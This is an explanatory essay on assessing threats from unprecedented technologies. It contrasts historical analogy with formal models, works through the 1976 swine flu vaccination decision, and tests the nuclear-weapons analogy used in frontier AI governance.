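# Historical analogy and formal models in judging threats from unprecedented technologies

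## The problem and the main ways of approaching it

Assessing the threat from a new technology means judging how much harm it could do, how likely that harm is, and what would reduce it. For most technologies, assessors start from records, such as insurers' data on building fires or regulators' data on aircraft crashes. An unprecedented technology has no such record, and governments usually have to decide whether to build it, restrict it or defend against it before it has one. The standard example is the nuclear weapon after 1945, and the current one is frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), which analysts often compare with nuclear weapons.

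Some technologies could cause disasters that have never happened, which leaves no record to study. Nobody has observed a thermonuclear war, and even its absence is hard to learn from. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the historian Francis Gavin, in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, sets out three rival explanations. Deterrence may have worked, the world may have been lucky, or conquest may have stopped being worthwhile for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. Eight decades of evidence have not shown which explanation is right.

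A technology can be unprecedented in several ways. It may produce a new physical effect, as nuclear fission did. It may do something familiar on a new scale. Air raids had burned cities before Hiroshima, but thermonuclear weapons could end a civilisation. It may give an old capability to new actors, such as a small state or a private group. Or it may work at a new speed. Gavin describes how, until 1950, the United States kept few forces in peacetime and could absorb the first blow, mobilise slowly and win a war of attrition. Nuclear weapons took away the time this strategy needed.

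It helps to know which kind of novelty a technology has, because each kind makes a different part of the historical record less useful. A new physical effect makes old casualty figures useless, but what historians know about how cabinets and general staffs behave may still apply. New owners can have the opposite effect. Few cases are new in every respect, since existing ministries, armies and firms usually handle the new device. But Gavin points out that if nuclear weapons transformed world politics, then history before 1945 presumably holds few lessons about them. Analysts would like to know how far the novelty extends before choosing a method, but they need a method partly to find that out.

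### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight sorted judgements of probability by what supports them. The chance of a six on a fair die follows from the die's symmetry. The chance that a house will burn down this year comes from counting fires among similar houses. Knight called a third kind of judgement an estimate, and his example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory. The manufacturer can weigh the available evidence and form a view, with some sense of how far to trust it, but has no set of sufficiently similar decisions to count. Economists now speak of *risk* where a probability is measurable and of *uncertainty* where it is not.

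Whether a risk can be measured affects how people can prepare for it. Champagne makers lose a fairly constant share of their bottles to bursting, and Knight observes that this loss becomes a fixed cost, like labour. Anyone who faces a measurable risk many times can budget for it, and anyone who faces it once can insure against it. A government contemplating one possible nuclear war can neither budget for the loss nor insure against it.

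Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, made a similar distinction. In his sense, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is only slightly so, and the weather is moderately so. The prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention are uncertain, and about these he wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had properly calculated the probabilities. A figure in a threat assessment may likewise be there because someone had to make a decision, even if no proper calculation supports it.

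Keynes and Knight both thought that people can reason about uncertainty they cannot measure. According to Dow's *Risk and uncertainty* (2019), Keynes treated uncertainty as a matter of degree and held that the weight of argument and several strands of reasoning can give grounds for belief where no frequency is available. Knight likewise saw a gradation between the fire insurer's situation and the manufacturer's. He wrote that nothing in experience is "absolutely unique", so any case can be put into some class if similarity is defined loosely enough. He doubted that anyone would extend a factory because of how often factory extensions in general succeed. But he noticed that judgements can also be grouped by the person who makes them, using how often that person has been right before.

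### Five methods

Analysts have two families of method for working under this kind of uncertainty. The first draws on history and the second on formal models.

A *historical analogy* is an inference that a new case will resemble a past one in some further way because the two are alike in known ways. Knight observed that much everyday reasoning has this form, since people expect things that are similar in some ways to behave similarly in certain others, even when they otherwise differ a great deal. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, had spent much of his career studying the Great Depression. He knew that central banks in the early 1930s had let a recession become a catastrophe by failing to supply money to the financial system, and he supplied it on an enormous scale. Gavin, in *The Lost Art Of Thinking Historically*, ranks this high among the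 reasons the crisis did not become a second Depression. This is one success picked with hindsight, and a fair test of historical analogy would also count the analogies that misled people.

*Historical contingency* is the dependence of an outcome on particular choices, people and accidents that could have been different. In the same episode, the response might have been slower or smaller if someone with different training had chaired the Federal Reserve that autumn. An analyst who attends to contingency asks which choices are still open and who will make them, and distrusts any account that makes the known outcome look inevitable.

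*Area knowledge* is detailed knowledge of a particular country, organisation, leader or technical field. Gavin, for example, uses his knowledge of the diplomacy to explain why NATO, the Western military alliance, planned in the 1950s to use nuclear weapons early and in large numbers. The alliance needed West German troops but did not want West Germany to have its own bomb, and the West Germans would not join a defence that fell back to France and left their country as the battlefield. By Gavin's account, this left NATO only the option of striking early and far to the east. To someone who doesn't know this history, the plan can look like the product of generals' enthusiasm for their weapons.

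A *rational-actor model* predicts behaviour by assuming that each party picks the action that best serves its goals, given what it knows. Suppose two nuclear powers can each either strike or wait, and each could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. Striking would then be suicidal, so while one side waits, the other does best to wait too. This is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If one side's missiles are unprotected, its opponent might gain by destroying them first, and the equilibrium can disappear. The economist Thomas Schelling made this style of argument famous. It leads to the definite and rather surprising conclusion that an enemy with well-protected missiles can be safer to live with than one whose missiles are exposed. The model does not account for accidental launches unless someone adds them.

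A *forecasting model* is an explicit calculation that turns data and stated assumptions into a prediction. For example, if a device's performance has doubled every year for five years, and we assume it will keep doubling, it will be 32 times higher after five more. People can't reasonably dispute the arithmetic, only the assumption, which anyone can inspect.

The families overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. The equilibrium above depends on what each government values, which someone has to learn from documents and people. Extrapolating a trend is itself an analogy between a technology's future and its past. Gavin contrasts the historian's habit of mind with economists' simple models and data-driven certainty, and says that history doesn't claim to predict. But a minister who asks how dangerous a technology is wants some sort of prediction, and historians who advise the minister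 are making one even if they don't put a number on it.

### Base rates and the scoring of forecasts

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on decision-making. After about a year he asked each member to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same point. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. Although he had already known this, his own estimate had been close to everyone else's. The team took another eight years to finish the book.

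The team had taken the *inside view*, which judges a case by its own details, here the chapters written so far and the plan for the rest. Kahneman's second question prompted the *outside view*, which judges a case by the record of similar cases. Those similar cases form the *reference class*, and the frequency of an outcome within it is the *base rate*, here 40 per cent for failure. Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate and then adjusting for what is special about the case. He also says the close match with the eight years was a fluke and proves nothing about the method.

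According to *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a review of the psychological research, managers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and their forecasts are too optimistic. People call even ordinary projects unprecedented, usually wrongly, so the same claim about a new technology needs evidence each time. When there is such evidence, it is still difficult to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to compare the technology with. One analyst may compare a new weapon with new weapons in general, another with weapons that can destroy a city, and each class has its own base rate. Even accurate statistics can mislead if the class is badly chosen. Knight cites figures in which American soldiers in the Philippines died at a lower rate than the population of the United States. This was because the general population included the old and the sick and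 the army did not, rather than because the islands were healthier.

Knight's other idea, to judge a prediction by the record of whoever makes it, requires a way of keeping score. Meteorologists had argued about this for more than half a century when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a measure for weather forecasts. The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over n forecasts one takes the average:

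B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability stated for event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Squaring the error makes stating one's honest belief the best strategy. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so making the forecast bolder or more cautious than one's belief worsens the expected score.

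The score is much less useful for rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster next year at 1 per cent and another puts it at 0.01 per cent. After a year without a disaster, both have nearly perfect scores, 0.0001 and 0.00000001, although their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. If the true risk were 1 per cent a year, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of three hundred such years in a row, so it would take roughly that long before the first forecaster looked clearly wrong.

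### How the rivalry of methods arose

The two families of approaches began to compete openly at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Bernard Brodie, an early nuclear strategist, had called for a study of strategy modelled on economics, because neither soldiers nor universities treated the subject rigorously. Such a study developed early in the Cold War, but Betts, in *Should Strategic Studies Survive?*, calls the results mixed, because theories of nuclear deterrence multiplied while the empirical study of war fell behind.

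RAND's mathematicians and social scientists each built a simulation of world politics, and both groups called theirs the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a study of RAND's archives, reconstructs both. In the mathematicians' version, which came first, in 1954, players jointly ran nineteen countries with simplified economies of five commodities. A fixed table set the effects of a hydrogen bomb, and one row removed half of the target's capital and 30 per cent of its population. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted political experts to help set up the model and supply its data, but to keep their intuition out of it after that. The game led to nuclear war several times. In one round the superpowers began by using hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing an invented Middle East, then occupied them both.

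RAND's social scientists thought the design absurd and answered with their own. Specialists on each region played its governments as they judged those governments would really behave, except that the American team could try any strategy it thought best. The game had no list of permitted moves, but referees could reject implausible ones, and a committee called Nature added famines, inventions and the deaths of important people. The group played four times between February 1955 and April 1956, the last time with three senior diplomats who gave it nearly all their working hours for a month. Nobody used a nuclear weapon. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959), two of the game's creators, valued it for teaching and for trying out a strategy before a government used it.

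*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the restraint to realism, which made players feel the weight of their decisions, and one participant did report that people who had called for bold policies became cautious once they had to make them. The comparison supports little more than that, because the games differed in their players, rules and secrecy, each ran only a handful of times, and, according to the study, nobody is certain why the mathematicians' players escalated. Restraint is also different from accuracy, and neither game produced forecasts that anyone scored.

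The more lasting disagreement was about where judgement belongs. Helmer wanted to confine it to the design stage. Paul Kecskemeti replied that the basic data of social science already involve interpretation, however much one quantifies afterwards. The social scientists were right about this, because the 30 per cent in the table was somebody's opinion about a war that had never happened. But Helmer's approach let a critic find the number and object to it, which is harder to do with a specialist's sense of what Moscow would tolerate. The mathematical style came to dominate Cold War writing on deterrence, while the social scientists' game spread to universities and the State Department.

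### Four questions in a threat judgement

People who disagree about a new technology are often answering different questions. A judgement about a threat contains at least these four:

1. How capable will the technology become, and when?
2. How will firms and governments act as it develops?
3. How much harm could follow?
4. What would a given policy change?

An American planner in 1946 had to estimate when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb (it tested one in August 1949), what Stalin would do with it, how much a war with such weapons would destroy, and whether secrecy, treaties or more American bombs would help. No single method covers all four questions. Forecasting models are best suited to the first, while rational-actor models and regional expertise are useful mostly for the second. The answer to the third depends on the technology's physical effects and on whatever base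 rates exist for comparable disasters.

The fourth question may be the hardest, because answering it requires judging what would have happened under a different policy, and even hindsight does not settle that. The number of nuclear-armed states is still in single digits half a century after the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which few observers at the time would have predicted. Gavin finds that the reasons are still disputed. Possible explanations include the treaty, the technical difficulty of building a bomb, a growing sense that such weapons were useless or immoral, and American pressure on allies as well as enemies.

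A single overall figure hides these parts. Two analysts may both put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent, one because she expects the technology to improve quickly but be handled carefully, and the other because he expects it to improve slowly but be handled recklessly. They should probably want different policies. The parts also affect one another, since a policy changes how firms behave and their spending changes how fast the technology improves.

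### Frontier AI in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the most capable public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They act as agents, singly or in large teams, and can often complete programming work that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, among the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported 2.5 per cent for the best agent, and thirteen months later *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent. There is less evidence about harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a laboratory trial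 with 153 novices in which AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks, but the models in that trial are now more than a year old. Several decisions are pending. The US Congress is considering tighter export controls on AI chips (*Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, The Washington Sun, December 2026), and the UN Secretary-General has asked governments to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, November 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, November 2026), and its competitors must now choose whether to slow down as well.

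## How to choose and test a historical analogy

### What makes an analogy a good argument

Philosophers call the past case in an analogy the *source* and the present one the *target*. An inference from source to target is never certain, and even a long list of similarities may do little to support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have living creatures because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but they provide very little evidence of life.

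Joseph Priestley had made a much better argument in 1769. Experimenters had found no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere, and a hollow shell of uniform density likewise exerts no gravitational force on anything inside it. Priestley suggested that electrical force, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance. He relied on a single similarity, but physicists already knew that the inverse-square law makes gravity cancel out inside a shell.

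The philosopher Mary Hesse called similarities between two cases *horizontal* relations, and links between features within a single case, especially causal links, *vertical* relations. Reid's argument had many horizontal relations but no vertical one, since he had no reason to think that having a moon leads to life. According to *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme*, Paul Bartha later objected that Hesse's own tests still relied too much on horizontal relations, and proposed examining what type of vertical relation an argument uses. Someone assessing a threat can apply this by asking what caused the outcome in the past case and whether the same cause is present now.

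Psychologists have reached a similar view. In Dedre Gentner's theory of *structure mapping*, people understand an analogy by lining up the relations in two cases, rather than their separate features, and then inferring that other relations connected to these in one case also hold in the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy* adds that lining cases up highlights differences between things that play the same role in both. In a comparison between a ban on missiles and a ban on nerve gas, for example, inspectors can count missile silos but may be unable to find gas canisters. This difference directly affects whether a ban would hold, whereas the difference in size between a missile and a canister matters only through its effect on inspection.

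In 1921, Keynes divided the features of two compared cases into a positive analogy (known likenesses), a negative analogy (known differences) and a neutral analogy (features of the source not yet confirmed or ruled out in the target). The conclusion of an analogical argument always comes from the neutral analogy, so the best way to test it is often to learn more about the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes between "plausible" meaning probable to some degree and "plausible" meaning only worth investigating. An analogy can show that a danger is worth investigating without showing that it is likely.

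### How decision-makers use analogies

It is hard to tell whether an analogy affects leaders' decisions or only how they defend them. In *Analogies at War*, Khong used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to argue that analogies shaped the American decision to fight in Vietnam in 1965. He argues that decision-makers use an analogy to define the situation, judge the stakes and find a response, and then to assess each option's chance of success, morality and dangers.

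Three precedents mattered most when American officials debated Vietnam in 1965. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and officials concluded that giving way in Vietnam would lead to a larger war. In Korea, American troops had driven back a communist invasion from the north, so officials saw Vietnam as the same kind of aggression and expected intervention to work. But China had entered the Korean War when American forces approached its border, and officials took that as a warning. The third precedent was the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. George Ball, the under secretary of state, used it to argue that the United States would lose as France had, but his colleagues rejected the comparison.

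Khong's best evidence that the analogies influenced the decision is that Korea helps explain how the United States intervened as well as why. President Johnson escalated gradually instead of attacking the North with full force, which makes sense if he worried that China would enter the war as it had in Korea. As an argument for intervening, though, the comparison had a weak vertical link. American troops had succeeded in Korea against an army that crossed a border and could be pushed back over it. In South Vietnam, much of the enemy force consisted of guerrillas living among the population, who couldn't be pushed back over a border in the same way.

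Similarities with no causal role can also influence people. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich described an invented international crisis to 42 political science students and asked what the United States should do. Some descriptions contained details that recalled the 1930s and the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars. Others recalled Vietnam, with refugees in small boats. The details had no bearing on the decision, but students who read the Second World War version recommended stronger intervention. The sample was small, but Gilovich found a similar effect among 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches, who were judging a subject they knew well. They gave higher ratings to invented players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position.

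Analogies persuade audiences too. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. When a president justified a foreign policy with a historical analogy, belief that he had chosen the best strategy was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than when he used no analogy. Other reasoned justifications worked about as well. The fact that an analogy persuades a cabinet or the public is therefore poor evidence that it is sound.

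### The procedure in *Thinking in Time*

In the late 1970s the historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt began a course at Harvard to teach future officials how to avoid mistaken analogies. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Teaching time*, they regarded historical comparison as a reflex that people can control but not give up. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) grew out of the course. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, summarises its methods, which an analyst can apply in roughly this order:

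1. Sort the facts of the present situation into what is known, what is unclear and what people presume. Analogies usually enter to fill gaps in the unclear column, and their conclusions then pass for knowledge.
2. For each analogy that anyone raises, list the likenesses and the differences. May thought a group needed more discussion if it had not found at least three of each.
3. Reconstruct the history of the issue on a timeline, going back as far as is practical, and ask who, what, when, where and why. An outline of the same steps from NASA's history office advises asking "What is the story?" before asking what the problem is.
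4. Have people put odds on what they expect, or say how much they would bet.
5. For each important presumption, ask what new evidence would change it. Neustadt and May named this "Alexander's question", after a doctor who asked it in 1976.
6. Check assumptions about the people and organisations involved against the events that formed them. Neustadt and May called this "placement".

Neustadt and May's main example of history used well is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers raised few analogies and examined them. They took seriously the comparison of a surprise air strike on Cuba to Pearl Harbor, and dropped less useful comparisons to the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade. The evidence for Neustadt and May's procedure comes from cases they chose, some as successes and others as what they called horror stories, so it is better regarded as a sensible checklist than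 as a tested method.

### The swine flu decision of 1976

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified the virus in his case and three others as swine flu. Specialists believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, many of them young adults. Since the late 1920s this type had seemed to live almost entirely in pigs.

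*The Swine Flu Affair*, which Neustadt and Fineberg wrote at the request of the next administration's health secretary, reconstructs what followed. By March doctors had confirmed thirteen illnesses at the camp, and blood samples suggested that the virus had infected as many as 500 recruits. Searches elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad found nobody else who had caught it from another person. The government's advisory committee on immunisation met on 10 March. Edwin Kilbourne, an expert who attended, thought a pandemic very likely. Most members privately put the chance between 2 and 20 per cent, but they didn't mention these figures to one another.

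As the warning moved up the government, a risk that most experts put at 20 percent or less was presented as a certainty within five days. On 13 March David Sencer, the CDC's director, finished a memo in which he called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility" and listed the link to 1918 among the facts. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He had apparently doubled the deaths of 1918 because the population had doubled.

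President Ford met a group of scientists on 24 March and asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He offered to hear doubts in private, waited in the Oval Office, and then announced that he would seek $135 million for enough vaccine for everyone in the country.

Vaccination began on 1 October, and clinics vaccinated more than 40 million civilians in about ten weeks, twice the number in any earlier flu season. The epidemic did not come, and Neustadt and Fineberg mention only one case that autumn, in Missouri, that investigators could not trace directly to pigs. Meanwhile, doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and occasionally fatal nerve disease, among vaccinated people. Early surveillance put the rate at about seven times normal, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, and the advisory committee received a figure of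 eleven times. The risk was still small, about 1 in 105,000 of developing the syndrome and 1 in 2 million of dying from it. History News Network gives totals of about 500 cases and more than 30 deaths. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed it on a mass scale.

### The procedure applied to 1976

If Sencer's staff had sorted what they knew from what was unclear, they would have listed as known the Fort Dix cases, the evidence of human transmission, the lack of cases elsewhere and the lack of antibodies in people under 50. They would have listed as unclear whether the virus would spread and how deadly it would be, because no laboratory test could measure its virulence.

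Most of the alarm came from leading experts' presumptions that a pandemic follows any major change in the flu virus's surface proteins and that such changes come about once a decade. Kilbourne had written in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so the next was due in 1979. But *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* lists only 1918, 1957 and 1968 as the century's pandemics. The gaps between those were thirty-nine and eleven years, too uneven to support a regular cycle.

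Listing the likenesses and differences would have raised the more basic question of whether the likenesses affected both spread and severity. The 1976 virus had surface proteins related to those of the 1918 virus, passed between people, and had infected young soldiers. The proteins mattered for spread because they determined who was immune. But nobody could show that they had also made the 1918 virus so lethal, and swine flu was mild when it last circulated among people, in the 1920s. The analogy therefore had a vertical, or causal, link for spread but none for severity. One difference was that doctors now had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many of the victims in 1918. Even at Fort Dix, an ordinary flu strain had displaced the new one.

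The virus had not spread beyond the camp by March 1976, but this was still consistent with the 1918 precedent. Sencer and Millar (2006) point out in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that in 1918 several months passed between an outbreak at Fort Riley in April and widespread flu in late summer.

A timeline would have included the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, which killed far fewer people than the one in 1918. It would also have explained some of the urgency, because the government had failed to get vaccine to most people in time in both years, and health officials badly wanted to do better. Placement might have shown how personal the 1918 precedent was. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, and his deputy, James Dickson, had both grown up with their fathers' stories of that pandemic.

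When Mathews asked for the probability of a pandemic, Dickson answered, "Unknown." Mathews took this to mean more than zero and thought that was enough to act on. Asking for numerical odds would have forced people to separate the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be severe if it did. Someone who put each at 2 per cent would get a 1 in 2,500 chance of a repeat of 1918. Someone who put spread at 20 per cent, and severity at one in three because one of the century's three pandemics had been a mass killer, would get 1 in 15. People with such different estimates could all raise their hands for the same programme without finding out that they disagreed.

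At the meeting on 10 March, Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, asked at what point, given the progress of both the disease and the preparations, the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest a possible answer in their closing chapter, *Reflections*. The government could have made the vaccine at once and begun injections only after a second outbreak of a stated size. Sencer had tied the decision to make the vaccine to the decision to give it, but only manufacturing had a deadline within two weeks, because it depended on the supply of fertilised hens' eggs.

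### Was the decision wrong or only unlucky?

Sencer and Millar, who ran the programme, defend it by arguing that overreaction is the better mistake when lives are at stake, and that if swine flu had spread, its dangers would have far outweighed the small risk from the vaccine. They also write that the CDC deliberately played down 1918 and that a member of Mathews's staff brought it up. The memo, which Neustadt and Fineberg quote, is evidence against this, since its second point is that a related virus killed 450,000 Americans in 1918–19.

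Their best argument is that the vaccine took two weeks to give immunity, and air travellers could spread flu across the country sooner than that. The programme's record gives this some support. In its busiest week clinics vaccinated 6.4 million people, and at that rate 200 million would have taken about seven months. But people who could see an epidemic coming would probably have queued for the vaccine. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed the vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak.

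Whether to vaccinate early depended on the missing probability, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a moderate pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans, and that vaccinating everyone beforehand would have saved 30,000 of them, compared with 20,000 if the government stored the vaccine and waited. (These three figures are invented.) If the pandemic came, waiting would lead to 10,000 more pandemic deaths. Vaccinating 200 million people at the observed risk of 1 death in 2 million would kill about 100 people whether it came or not. Counting only deaths, vaccinating early is better only if the chance of a pandemic is above 1 per cent.

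The committee's private odds in March were above that line. By October the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak, and someone who had started at 2 per cent should probably have been below it, although someone who had started at 20 per cent might not have been. So making the vaccine was reasonable, and even planning to use it was defensible. The mistake was to commit in March to vaccinating everyone without deciding what would change the plan. It would have been a mistake even if an epidemic had followed. The side effect was at least partly bad luck. A CDC doctor had expected some neurological complications, but nobody knew how common they would be. In later planning for a flu pandemic, federal officials said they would hold the vaccine until there were signs that a pandemic had begun, History News Network reports.

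### Structured analogies

Neustadt and May's procedure can improve a discussion, but it leaves people to turn their lists into a forecast however they like. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed a stricter procedure, which did better than unaided experts when they tested it on eight conflicts. It works as follows:

1. An administrator describes the target situation and the possible outcomes.
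2. Each expert lists past cases that resemble it. Green (2004), in *Structured analogies in forecasting*, asks for as many as the expert can think of.
3. The expert rates how similar each case is to the target.
4. The expert matches the outcome of each case to one of the possible outcomes of the target.
5. The administrator derives the forecast from these answers by a fixed rule.

If an administrator does the last step, experts can't adjust the forecast after seeing what their cases imply. Suppose the question is whether two rival states will agree within five years to stop testing a new weapon that disables satellites. One expert supplies four cases and rates each one's similarity to the current situation from 0 to 10.

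| Invented case | Similarity | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival states, new naval mine | 8 | No agreement |
| Rival states, new nerve gas | 6 | Agreement |
| Allied states, new radar jammer | 5 | Agreement |
| Rival states, new fighter aircraft | 1 | No agreement |

One possible rule takes the outcome of the most similar case, which gives a forecast of no agreement. Another weights every case by its similarity. The ratings add up to 20, and the cases that ended in agreement account for 11, so this rule gives a 55 per cent chance of agreement. The two rules give different forecasts here, so the administrator has to choose one before seeing the answers.

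The weighted rule uses only the relative sizes of the ratings, so the result would still be 55 per cent if the expert had halved every rating. Four poor analogies can therefore produce the same figure as four good ones, which is a drawback for unprecedented technologies, and an analyst should report the ratings along with the forecast. Experts may also base their ratings on surface likeness. Asking them to write down what caused each outcome, and whether that cause is present in the target, would help. A fixed rule can't correct for cases missing from the list, and experts may remember a famous arms race more easily than a little-known agreement that held.

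### Signs of a bad analogy

The easiest sign to spot is reliance on a single precedent. The political scientist George warned against drawing lessons from one case, and Blair and colleagues report that May's earlier work found that policymakers tend to rely on the first comparison that comes to mind. It is often possible to look for more cases even when a threat seems new. Historians at Harvard's Belfer Center began with 50 earlier cases when considering how the United States should respond to the Islamic State group. They also questioned the comparison with al-Qaeda that the administration seemed to favour, because the two groups probably had different structures. Killing a leader may cripple an organisation that depends on its leadership but do much less damage to a loose network.

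It is harder to tell whether someone chose a case after reaching the conclusion, because the finished memo can look the same either way. The dates of earlier drafts and meetings may help. It may also help to ask the advocate what they would recommend if they were wrong about the precedent. If the recommendation would stay the same, the precedent was not a reason for it. Another warning sign is that everyone in a debate favours a precedent that supports the policy they already wanted.

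Sometimes an advocate of an analogy never lists the differences between the two cases. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* discusses critics who compared letting Russia keep eastern Ukraine with letting Germany take the Sudetenland, the part of Czechoslovakia given up at Munich. Russia has nuclear weapons, and Nazi Germany did not. Someone could still defend the comparison, but they would have to explain why the lesson holds even though nuclear weapons change the risk of confronting Russia.

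## Testing the analogies used for frontier AI

People have compared AI with fire, the human brain, a parrot, first contact with aliens and much else. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas lists 55 such comparisons. He argues that the choice of comparison affects which risks reach the political agenda and which remedies look feasible, although the effect has limits. In a 2011 experiment that he cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement than people who read about it as a "virus", but most people in both groups preferred law enforcement.

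The leading comparisons in frontier AI policy are with nuclear weapons and electricity. Electricity represents *general-purpose technologies*, which many industries adopt for many purposes. The two comparisons support opposite policies, because governments keep nuclear weapons from almost everyone but spent much of the twentieth century trying to get electricity to everyone.

### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

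*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) gives two examples of nuclear comparisons from the American government. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who want to restrain AI also use nuclear precedents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons.

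To find out what researchers had learned from the comparison, Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works, then followed up their reference lists. She kept 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, studied a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and made recommendations. Because of these criteria, most of the sample probably comes from people who found the comparison worth pursuing, so it is a poor guide to how often the comparison misleads, though a good one to how they use it.

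Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. One is the early development of a transformative technology. Toby Ord, for example, found that Soviet spies got through even the Manhattan Project's security. He concluded that AI developers can't safely put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, since rivals would be close behind. A second area, international strategy, covers arms races and includes proposals to deter a rival's AI project by threatening to disable it. A third is international institutions, where researchers ask whether AI needs its own IAEA and what its inspectors could check. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, where the usual model is nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Researchers borrow liability arrangements for disasters, systems for reporting near-accidents, and rules that make an operator prove in advance that a risk is below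 a set limit.

Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful without a close match, so critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons overlook much of its value. It can supply concepts such as deterrence and stability, draw attention to approaches that failed, and make bold proposals respectable because governments once seriously considered something equally drastic.

Hatz is right about concepts and bold proposals, which have to be justified in their new setting anyway. Warnings and hopeful lessons still require the two cases to be causally similar. She also counts it as a warning when researchers find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. That finding does come from a difference between the cases, but it depends more on facts about AI than on history.

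### Likenesses and differences

Frontier AI and nuclear technology both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and dangerous uses, and matter to the rivalry between great powers. Some experts believe that both could kill people on an enormous scale. These similarities do not explain why nuclear controls have worked where they have, and the differences that matter are the ones that affect those controls.

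The most important difference between nuclear weapons and frontier AI is the material. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can weigh. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. Frontier AI needs chips, data, electricity and skilled engineers, and the product is a file of *weights*, the numbers that a model acquires in training. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that people can copy such knowledge indefinitely, whereas nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in a few places.

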